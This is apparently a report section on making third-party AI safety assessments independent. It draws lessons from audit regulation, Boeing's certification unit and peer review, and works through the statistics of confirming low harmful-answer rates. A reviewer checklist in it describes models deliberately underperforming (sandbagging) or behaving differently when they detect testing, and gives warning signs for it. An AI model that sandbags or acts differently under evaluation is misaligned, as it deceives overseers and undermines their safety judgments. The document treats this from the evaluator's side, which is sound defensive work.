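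They would also abolish a planned requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies appoint at least one independent person to evaluate how the firm had judged its own quality system. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued this person could not reliably resist commercial pressure, because the firm would choose and pay her and could remove her. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the board's investor advisory group, had written to the board in July that an effective system needs some form of independent challenge and that the board might have overestimated the cost. Board member George Botic would have preferred to keep the requirement for the five largest firms.

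Logothetis's diagnosis is sound, and it applies equally to an AI assessor that picks its own impartiality committee. It is at least as good a reason to let someone else control the outsiders' appointment and pay as it is to have no outsiders. He acknowledged that stronger arrangements were conceivable but thought they would be hard to create for private firms.

### The separation of audit from consulting in Britain

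Britain's competition authority was concerned in 2019 that the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earned much more from other services than from auditing. It recommended that each firm run its audit practice almost as a separate business. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published principles for this "operational separation" in 2020, and its *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) announced that all four had completed it.

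Each audit practice now has a board with an outside chair and a majority of outside members. A committee made up only of outside board members oversees partners' pay and promotion. The practice publishes its own profits and must earn at least 75% of its revenue from audit work. It pays market prices for help from tax or valuation specialists elsewhere in the firm and receives no fee for introducing clients to them. A named senior manager confirms to the regulator every year that the firm has followed the principles.

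Some of the arrangement is weaker than it looks. The 2020 text, reproduced by KPMG (2020), let the audit board "require changes" to an audit strategy that conflicted with the regulator's aims, but the 2024 text lets it only "recommend changes". The government also abandoned plans in January 2026 for a law to back the scheme with legal powers, so the firms' participation remains voluntary. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) is favourable overall and draws largely on interviews with the firms and their outside directors. But some of those directors warned against overstating their influence, because the practices' executives still have much of the responsibility for culture and quality.

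In July 2026 the FRC judged all four firms "materially compliant" and credited separation with improving audit quality. It fully assessed two firms and relied on written confirmations from the other two, under a trial in which the two pairs swap roles each year.

The regulator's inspection results improved while the firms were separating their practices. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) reports that, at the six largest firms, the share of inspected audits needing no more than limited improvements rose from 70% in 2020/21 to 86% in 2024/25. Separation may have contributed, but the firms also spent heavily on quality and adopted ISQM 1 during those years. One of the six, Forvis Mazars, improved from 44% to 90% in one year although the scheme did not cover it. The 90% figure rests on only ten inspected audits, but the improvement suggests that other causes can produce large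 gains.

Operational separation protects auditors from consultants who want to sell to the client, but the audit practice still wants to keep the audit fee. In the 2025/26 inspections, the FRC found faults in 36% of the cases where it examined ethics and independence, down from 53% a year earlier. These inspections covered firms of all sizes and produced only five such findings. An AI assessor that sells no consulting would gain little from this separation, but it could still have outsiders oversee pay and promotion.

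### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Boeing illustrates the risk of having safety staff depend on managers with commercial goals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to review all of Boeing's new designs and relies on company employees for much of the work (Stars and Stripes, 2021). More than 1,000 Boeing employees work in a unit that approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them.

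Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A redesign had made the system involved in the crashes much riskier, and investigators found that Boeing's own employees then approved it, according to Aviación al Día (2021). In a 2016 Boeing survey, nearly 40% of 523 employees who did certification work perceived "potential undue pressure" from managers, AviTrader reports. The FAA later alleged that staff in two units had reported to managers outside the approved structure from November 2017 to July 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

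In 2021 Boeing moved the unit's management away from its design engineers and business divisions, and a year later it appointed a neutral adviser members could take concerns to. Congress had ordered an outside review, and the resulting report, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024), drew on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed.

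Several of the panel's findings explain how this was possible:

- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper".
- The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.
- FAA staff described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the engineer and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.
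- Boeing had no measurements to show whether its reforms were working.

In a complaint the same year, a union said Boeing had given two engineers in the unit "identical" negative evaluations after they disputed company practices for six months, according to Fortune (2024). Such evaluations affect raises, promotions and layoffs. Boeing said it had zero tolerance for retaliation.

Pressure continued after the reorganisation. The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pushed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and other violations from September 2023 to February 2024. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (Department of Transportation Office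 of Inspector General, 2024) found that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It had already taken back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, the inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning that power. In a trial described in FAA (2026), Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks from September 2025. The FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and it returned the power in full in July 2026.

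By alternating weeks with Boeing, the FAA could compare its findings with the company's, which is much better than relying on a new organisation chart. But everyone at Boeing knew the comparison was under way. It also covered only the final check on finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence of whether an engineer could now block a dangerous design.

At an organisation that assesses AI, a reviewer who reports to the head of quality is not well protected if the director responsible for revenue still sets her pay, writes her appraisal or decides whom to lay off.

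### Internal audit at AI developers

AI developers can also check themselves through an internal audit department, whose staff test the company's controls and report to its board instead of its managers. Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argued that such a department would give boards a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He also warned that senior managers could capture it.

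Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares an in-house department, an outside provider and a mixture of the two. It favours a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, because the chief auditor could keep the most sensitive material within the company.

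Internal auditors could be very useful to an outside assessor. They can test safeguards all year, while an outsider may have only a few weeks. The outsider could read their records, repeat a sample of the tests and concentrate on whatever looks weak. Internal auditors can also check whether the company repairs a fault after the outsiders have left. Their year-round presence matters because, on figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, a major model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one model would miss about two releases in three.

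An outsider who accepted the internal auditors' conclusions without repeating any tests would add little. The company employs those auditors, so people outside it may regard their work as "marking one's own homework". Reporting to the board or its audit committee gives them little protection if the board wants the model released. If they recently worked on the company's safety team, they may also be auditing controls they helped design.

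An organisation that outsources its internal audit still needs a separate assessment. If the same firm did both jobs, it would rely on its own checks, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

### Permissions in the certification software

An assessing organisation can enforce some of its rules through the software that produces its certificates. The software can block people from approving their own reports, whereas a written policy relies on them to remember and obey it. The table shows an invented example for a small organisation.

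| Account | Draft report | Edit evidence | Approve | Issue certificate | Override a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment team | Yes | Until submission | No | No | No |
| Second reviewer | No | No | Yes, if not an author | No | No |
| Certificate officer | No | No | No | Yes, after approval | No |
| Director | No | No | No | No | Yes, with a written reason |
| Sales staff | No | No | No | No | No |
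| Software administrator | No | No | No | No | No |

In a small organisation, the second reviewer of one assessment may lead another, so job titles alone can't determine who may approve a file. The software records every account that has written or edited anything in the file and blocks all of them from approving it, whatever their current role.

Approval also covers only one version of the report and evidence. If anyone changes a sentence or a test result afterwards, the approval lapses and the certificate officer cannot issue the certificate until the reviewer has looked again. The team can correct mistakes after submission, but the software keeps the original beside the correction.

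Suppose a developer wants its certificate on Friday, in time for a product launch. The lead assessor finishes on Thursday evening, and the only reviewer is ill. The lead tries to approve the report herself, but the software blocks her. The administrator gives her a reviewer's role, but the software still blocks her because she wrote the report under the same account. The director can override the block by entering a reason. The software immediately sends that reason, the names of those involved and a copy of the file to a member of the impartiality committee who works elsewhere. It also marks the certificate as issued without a second review.

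The override rule is structural if the committee member can suspend the certificate, or report the override to an accreditation body that can, because the director then has to expect consequences. If the committee member can only read the message, the rule is a workflow norm that produces good records of overrides.

### How people get round the permissions

The most common way to bypass the table is to share an account. The reviewer goes on holiday and leaves her password with the lead assessor, who approves her own report under the reviewer's name. The log then records two people, although only one was involved. Giving each person a physical security key makes this harder, though people can lend keys too. The committee member could look for approvals made from the lead's computer, or within a few minutes of a 200-page report being submitted.

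Pressure from a director who manages both the lead and the reviewer is harder to detect, because the log is accurate. The lead writes the report and the reviewer approves it, but the director decides both their bonuses and has told them how much the client matters. Software can check that two accounts belong to different people, but not whether the reviewer felt free to refuse. Boeing's unit had separate roles and approved procedures, but its members still feared for their pay. Someone outside the director's control therefore has to set the reviewer's pay and decide whether she keeps her job.

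Overrides can also become routine. If an organisation issues 100 certificates a year and overrides the block four times, the committee member can investigate each case. At 40 overrides a year, she will probably stop reading the messages closely. The organisation could set a limit, such as five overrides a year, after which the software issues no more certificates until the accreditation body has investigated. The director must not be able to raise the limit, and the committee needs its own copy of the log in case the administrator alters the original.

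A strict limit on overrides may, however, tempt people to share accounts. If one reviewer serves four busy teams, borrowing her password will seem a sensible way to meet a deadline. The organisation needs enough qualified reviewers, including cover for illness and holidays, or staff will keep finding ways around the block.

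## How a second-reviewer gate works, step by step

Software can hold back a certificate until a second reviewer approves it, but it cannot make the reviewer examine the work. Financial auditing has detailed rules for what the reviewer must do in this procedure, which accountants call an engagement quality review (an engagement is one job for one client). The main American rule is the PCAOB's *AS 1220*.

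### The American standard

AS 1220 requires a second review of every audit conducted under the PCAOB's standards, even if the firm considers the client low-risk. It also covers reviews of companies' interim financial statements and certain reports on brokers and dealers.

A reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, and she must know enough to have led the audit. The firm can also use an outside reviewer. The reviewer and any assistants must be independent of the client. The reviewer may not make decisions for the audit team or take over its duties, since she would be judging her own work.

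A person who led either of a company's previous two audits may not review the current one. Companies normally have one audit a year, so a former lead partner must wait about two years. Firms small enough to be exempt from the SEC's partner rotation rule are also exempt from this wait.

The reviewer talks to the team and reads its documents. She concentrates on the team's significant judgments and does not redo the audit. She has to examine:

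- how the team planned the audit, including how large an error it decided would matter;
- how it assessed and responded to the most serious risks, including fraud, and any serious risk that she has noticed herself;
- the errors and weak controls it found, and what it did about them;
- its evaluation of the firm's independence from the client;
- its final summary of significant issues, after which the lead partner must confirm to her that none is still open;
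- the accounts, the audit report and the other information that the company will file with them;
- whether it consulted others on difficult questions and told the audit committee, managers and regulators what they needed to know.

She must also judge whether the documents she has read support the team's conclusions. She may approve the report only if she is not aware of a "significant engagement deficiency", which can take four forms:

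- the team did not obtain enough appropriate evidence;
- the team reached the wrong overall conclusion;
- the report is not appropriate in the circumstances;
- the firm is not independent of the client.

The reviewer can block a report for insufficient evidence, even if its conclusion later turns out to be true. The firm may not let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it. If the firm later reissues the report and has to check what has happened since, it needs the reviewer's approval again.

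The second reviewer's records must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what she did. They identify her and her assistants, the documents they read, and either the date of her approval or her reasons for refusing it. The records go into the audit file even if she refuses approval.

The phrase "not aware of" is the weak point, because a reviewer who reads little will be aware of little. Only the requirement to work with due professional care prevents her from approving on that basis. Careless reviews are a real problem. O'Bannon (2023) reported in *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* that the PCAOB criticised 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022 over their handling of these reviews. Amendments to AS 1220 that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave the approval rule, the waiting period and the four deficiencies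 unchanged.

### When the firm decides whether to have a review

International standards give the firm more discretion. ISQM 1, the firm-wide quality standard, determines which jobs need a second review, and ISQM 2 governs how the reviewer works. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) make a review compulsory for audits of publicly traded companies and wherever the law requires one. For all other work, the firm decides whether a review is an appropriate response to a risk to quality.

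Because an assessment of an AI developer's safeguards is not an audit of its accounts, an accounting firm that did such an assessment under these standards could decide whether to have a second review, unless a law required one. The IAASB's examples of suitable cases include highly complex work, work that needs specialised skills and clients in emerging industries, all of which apply to frontier AI. But the board accepts that a firm may find no such cases among its engagements, and a firm that wants to save money has a reason to conclude that it has none.

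When a job needs a review, ISQM 2 is stricter than AS 1220 in some respects. The AASC's *Philippine Standard on Quality Management 2* (2021), which adopts the international text for the Philippines, requires a reviewer to have enough time and appropriate authority. It warns that a reviewer has less authority if she reports to the lead partner or he sets her pay. A former lead partner must wait at least two years before becoming the reviewer, because the same judgments tend to recur from one audit to the next. Small firms are not exempt, but they can hire an outside reviewer.

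The lead partner may not date the report until the reviewer tells him that her review is complete. If he does not resolve her concerns, she notifies a designated person in the firm that she cannot complete the review. The firm may then involve a professional body or regulator, but ISQM 2 does not require it to.

### Certification decisions by people outside the audit team

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, the people who decide on a certificate must not be those who carried out the audit. The NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, lists this clause alongside the additional rules in ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems. The people who make the decision must know about AI as well as auditing. Before they grant a certificate, someone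 must check that the audit team's information is sufficient and that the client has corrected any major failures.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, has a similar rule. European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) quotes it and confirms that the certifier's clients may not sit on the committee that makes certification decisions. One person may both review the work and make the decision, as long as she took no part in the evaluation. A revised edition of the standard had reached its final draft by August 2026, according to DIN Media's *Conformity assessment* (2026).

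This is stronger than AS 1220 in one respect, because the audit team only recommends a certificate and someone else must decide to grant it. An accounting firm's reviewer can only withhold her agreement from a report that the lead partner has already decided to issue.

It is weaker in other respects. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the file for a first certificate must contain at least the audit report, comments on any failures, two confirmations and a recommendation. The people deciding can ask for more, but the standard does not require them to see the team's working papers. After a yearly check-up, a certifier may also keep a certificate in force based solely on the lead auditor's conclusion, provided it refers serious problems to someone else and monitors its auditors' reports.

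A rule that keeps auditors out of the certification decision can still let in people with a commercial interest in it. European Accreditation's *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest* (2017) addresses whether a sales agent may decide on the certificate of a client he brought in. It says that no clause specifically forbids this, but that the general rules on conflicts of interest exclude an agent whose commission depends on the result. An AI standard should state this exclusion explicitly.

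### What separates a gate from advice

The second reviewer must have the power to block the certificate, or her opinion is only advice. The certificate must also require her explicit approval. If it goes out automatically when she hasn't replied within five days, it could be issued just because she was too busy to review it.

The second reviewer needs the working papers because a report contains only what its authors chose to include. It might truthfully state that a model refused all 50 dangerous requests, while the logs show that the team sent 70 and discarded 20 without recording why. For an AI assessment, the working papers should include every prompt and answer, the scores, the analysis code and the correspondence with the developer about access. The reviewer should choose what to sample. If one answer in ten has the wrong score, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including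 at least one mistake. The contract with the developer has to give her the same access as the team, or confidentiality will become a reason to show her only the report.

The second reviewer needs enough time even when the deadline is close or the budget is tight. The assessing organisation could set a minimum number of working days between delivery of the complete file and the earliest date of issue. It should also reserve the budget for her hours before the work begins, so that a lead assessor who overspends on testing cannot recover the money by shortening the review.

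Finally, neither the lead assessor nor the lead's boss may have the final say in a dispute. AS 1220 contains no appeal procedure, so a report without the reviewer's approval stays in the firm, but the text does not expressly stop a firm from replacing a stubborn reviewer with a more agreeable one. An AI gate could send disputes to a small panel from outside the assessment team, with at least one member from outside the organisation, and withhold the certificate until the panel decides. The organisation would report every dispute and every replaced reviewer to its accreditation body. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements between auditors and developers, and those arbitrators could also serve on the panel.

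### A gate for AI safety assessments

A second-reviewer gate for AI audits should cover every assessment that ends in a certificate or a published conclusion about a frontier system. If assessors could decide which jobs are risky enough to need a second review, they would be tempted to save money by skipping reviews, as ISQM 1 permits. Private feedback to a developer during testing could go without a second review, since nobody outside the developer relies on it.

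The reviewer should be able to lead the assessment herself, as AS 1220 requires of accountants. Few people know enough about biology, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models to lead it alone. The approach in ISQM 2 would suit AI well. It lets the reviewer use specialist assistants who meet the same independence rules, while she keeps overall responsibility.

The waiting period for second reviewers should be measured in calendar time and last at least two years. An assessor that tests four of a developer's models a year would complete two assessments in six months, so a bar based on AS 1220's two preceding audits would expire far too soon. The gate should also exclude anyone who designed the tests, whether or not that person led the assessment.

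ISQM 2 encourages reviewers to look at the work in stages. For AI audits, the best times are before testing starts, when the main results are in, and when the report is complete. At the planning stage, the reviewer must avoid becoming a member of the team. She can say that a planned test is too small to support a claim, but the team should design the replacement.

Reviewers of AI evaluations have few established standards to check the work against. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration, which means the team writes down its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. The reviewer can then compare what the team did with what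 it planned.

The closest thing to a shared checklist is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from a group of governments. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, but much of its advice applies to them. Drawing on these sources, a reviewer could check nine things:

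- Scope against the claim: an audit of whether staff followed procedures cannot support a claim that the safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic limited its outside compliance reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The certificate for such a review has to state the limit.
- Model version: the model, filters and settings that the team tested should match those that customers receive. The certificate should identify them, so that readers can tell when an update has made it out of date.
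- Effort to draw out the capability: a model can look harmless because the tester used poor prompts or stopped too soon. The reviewer compares the team's skill, tools and time with those of a serious attacker, and reads some failed attempts. If the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, she asks whether the team tested it without its safeguards.
- Different behaviour under test: a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or may have seen the questions in training. Warning signs include mistakes on easy questions, reasoning that mentions being tested, and a large change in behaviour when the same task looks more like ordinary use.
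- Sample size: the number of trials must be large enough for the precision of the claim, and the trials must differ from one another.
- Unreported failures: the reviewer compares the log of all runs with the results in the report and asks for the reason behind each exclusion. She also looks at how often the team changed its prompts or scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record every such change and to check automated scores against human judgments.
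- Limits on access: Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, meaning that they should assume the missing evidence was unfavourable. The reviewer checks that the team listed every refusal and did so.
- The team's independence: she compares the team's declarations with whatever outside records exist, including records of shareholdings and job offers. Someone else has to check hers.
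- Whether the conclusion follows: she asks whether the team could easily have obtained the same evidence if the claim were false.

The last check often catches problems that the others miss, because a careful test can still be followed by an exaggerated sentence.

### A claim of less than 1% based on 50 trials

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests for help making toxic chemicals. An assessment team draws 50 requests at random from a large collection and sends them to the model. The team gets no harmful answers, so it writes a report confirming the claim.

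The reviewer asks how high the true rate could be. If the model answers harmfully at a rate p, the chance of getting no harmful answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The result is therefore compatible with a harmful-response rate of almost 6%. A model with a true rate of 3%, three times the claimed limit, would pass this test 22% of the time.

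To support the claim at the same level of confidence, the team needs enough clean trials to bring the upper bound below 1%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation, which is 6% for 50 trials and 1% for 300. The table also shows how much difference a few failures make.

| Harmful answers | Trials | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
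|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 2 | 300 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 628 | 1.0% |

#### The file goes back

The team has not obtained enough evidence, so the reviewer cannot approve the report. She returns the file with this calculation and a written reason. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous, or even that the claim is false.

She has also checked the logs. They contain 58 runs, eight more than the report mentions. In each of those eight, the connection failed and the model gave no answer, so leaving them out was reasonable, and the report only needs a sentence to explain it. The model version is a bigger problem, because the team tested a version two weeks older than the one on sale and the developer has changed a filter since then. The 50 clean trials therefore cannot count towards the 300.

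The lead assessor can now scale back the claim or do more testing. With the first option, the team could report almost immediately that it found no harmful answers in 50 trials of an earlier version, and that the true rate for that version could have been as high as 6%. This is accurate, but the developer wants support for its 1% figure, so the team decides to test again.

#### Further tests

Before starting, the team commits to running 300 trials of the version on sale and reporting all of them. Without that commitment, it could run a batch of 300, find a harmful answer, and try again with a new batch. A model with a true rate of harmful answers of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one batch, but almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

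The 300 requests also have to be different enough to count separately. Suppose the team writes 30 requests in ten wordings each. If the model's answers to different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, hardly more than the team had at first. More advanced methods can estimate this kind of uncertainty from the results. NIST applied one such method, generalised linear mixed models, to tests of 22 language models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

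The number of trials needed also depends on how accurately the answers are scored. If an automated grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the team needs 373 trials without a recorded failure to support the 1% claim. The reviewer therefore asks for evidence of the grader's accuracy before she accepts 300 trials. In this case, a chemist reads all the answers.

#### Approval, a smaller claim or refusal

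If the new tests produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.99%. The reviewer can then approve a statement that the team is 95% confident that the version on sale gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests like those tested. She deletes a sentence stating that criminals cannot use the model to make chemical weapons, because at a rate of 1% per attempt, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

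If the tests produce two harmful answers, the upper bound is 2.1%, so they don't confirm the 1% claim even though the observed rate is 0.67%. The reviewer could still approve a report that put the rate below 2.5% and stated that the team had not confirmed the claim. The team could also plan a new, larger test. With 628 trials, it could allow up to two failures and still support the claim, provided it chose that number in advance and disclosed the earlier result.

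The developer may insist on the original wording, and the lead assessor may agree because 0.67% is less than 1%. The reviewer then refuses in writing and the dispute goes to the panel. If the panel agrees with her, the organisation issues no certificate. The developer can still publish its own figure but cannot say the assessor confirmed it. The panel might instead overrule her, for example because the agreed criteria required only a best estimate. Its members would then sign that decision themselves, and her refusal would stay on file.

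The 95% confidence level is also a choice the team should make at the start. A 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit may be acceptable for rude answers but not for help with chemical weapons. Supporting the same claim at 99% confidence would take 459 clean trials.

### Cost, delay and diluted responsibility

A second review takes up the time of scarce and expensive people. If an assessment takes 60 working days and the review takes four, the review adds about 7% to the labour. The further tests in the example would add more, since the chemist would need 50 hours to read all 300 answers at ten minutes each. But the team needed those tests to support its claim whether or not anyone reviewed its work, and it could have avoided most of that work by claiming less.

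Accounting regulators seem to consider the review worth its price. The PCAOB's cost-saving amendments of September 2026 left the review of individual audits alone.

Small assessors may have nobody eligible to do the review. Two of them could review each other's work, but each would then have a reason to be lenient in the hope of leniency in return. Having an accreditation body assign reviewers from a shared pool would be better. Developers would have to let more people see their secrets, so the pool would need common security rules and standard confidentiality agreements.

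Delay is a stronger objection in AI than in accounting, because a few weeks can be much of the time before a model's successor appears. Reviewing in stages removes much of the delay. In the example, a reviewer who saw the plan would have noticed on the first day that 50 trials could not support a 1% claim. Frequent updates are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on and lose its full status when one of them changes materially. The second reviewer could then recheck only the parts the change affected, although experts have not yet agreed on what counts as a material change to an AI system.

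A reviewer may also be too cautious, since people will blame her for approving a bad certificate but seldom for delaying a good one. She should have to base each refusal on a criterion that the team accepted before testing, and the panel should be able to decide within days.

Diluted responsibility could do the most damage. A lead assessor who expects someone else to catch mistakes may check less carefully, and the reviewer may trust a colleague with a good reputation. Suppose a lead working alone catches 80% of the serious flaws in a draft, and a reviewer catches half of the rest. Together they catch 90%. If the lead relaxes and catches only 60%, the total falls to 80%, no more than the lead would have caught alone.

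AS 1220 and ISQM 2 both leave the lead partner fully responsible for the audit. To help enforce that rule in AI audits, the organisation could preserve the draft as the lead submitted it and take its flaws into account when setting the lead's pay. The reviewer could sign a separate statement listing what she examined, so that an inspector who later finds a flaw can tell whether the reviewer missed it or never looked at that part of the file.

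## How many weak assessments a second reviewer catches

A reviewer who would find half of all serious flaws on her own will usually find fewer than half of those that get past the lead assessor, because two people tend to miss the same things. If the assessor misses a flaw with probability q₁ and the reviewer would miss it with probability q₂, the probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

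where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and positive if they share blind spots. The table uses an assessor who misses 40% of flaws and a reviewer who would miss 50%.

| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | Share of the assessor's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1% |

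At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer catches fewer than one in five of the flaws that reach her. A less skilled reviewer who missed 70% of flaws, but independently of the assessor, would do better, because the two of them together would miss only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of all flaws.

Shared training, shared evidence and a shared employer all raise the correlation between two reviewers' misses. Differences in how hard flaws are to find also raise it, even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall, but both miss 25% of the flaws, compared with 16% if their misses were unrelated. The correlation is about 0.38. If the developer has withheld the evidence of a flaw, both reviewers will miss it.

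### US audits that had already passed a second review

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, publishes the best figures on weak work that gets through a second review. It inspects a selection of finished listed-company audits, all of which should already have had a second review. Its most serious category, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence, a problem the second reviewer should have noticed.

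*Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The rate fell to 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG, but 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO. Across all firms inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

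Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so these figures are not estimates for all audits. In 2025, they chose 48 Deloitte audits for risk, 12 at random and four for special topics, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. In 2024, too, none of Deloitte's 12 randomly chosen audits was deficient. But with no deficiencies in 24 random picks, the true rate could still be almost 12%, at 95% confidence. In 2023, the deficiency rate was 21% both for audits chosen for risk (nine of 42) and for the rest (three of 14).

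Inspectors also examine only part of each audit, so they may miss deficiencies in the rest. And an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the profession's view, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts.

#### The sudden fall in 2025

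Second reviewers may have become better at catching weak audits, but the drop in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8% is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. The article puts the odds of a change that large happening by chance at one in 6,000, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed.

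The article suggests that the improvement may come from changes in the inspections. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the board did not publish a staff study explaining the improvement, though it had published one the year before. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but the article acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. By contrast, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that in a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions, the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

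Even a perfectly accurate deficiency rate would not show how many weak audits the reviewers caught. If 30% of draft audits were weak and 8% were still weak after review, the reviewers caught 73% of the weak ones. If only 10% of drafts were weak and the rate after review was the same 8%, they caught 20%. Someone would have to inspect the drafts before the second review to tell these cases apart.

#### Evidence about the reviewers

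The PCAOB criticised 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022 over their second reviews, which shows that poor reviews are common but not how many flaws they let through. Enforcement cases are even less representative, because regulators pursue the worst conduct they discover. The SEC and PCAOB cases examined by Messier, Kozloski and Kochetova-Kozloski (2010) were against individual reviewers, so reviewers do face personal risk. Sometimes no review takes place, as when the SEC found that the accounting firm BF Borgers's files falsely showed a second reviewer's approval and, in May 2024, permanently barred the firm from practising before it.

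Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2005) ran an exploratory experiment in which audit partners judged whether a company's goodwill, an asset it records when it buys another business, had lost value. Reviewers new to the client were more likely to say it had than those who had reviewed the client before. The experiment did not establish who was right, but it suggests that a reviewer's history with a client affects what she is willing to challenge.

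### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors. Medical journals have done this with peer reviewers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports helped them find more.

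Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three papers with planted errors. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors, and 418 to 522 people reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about three of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

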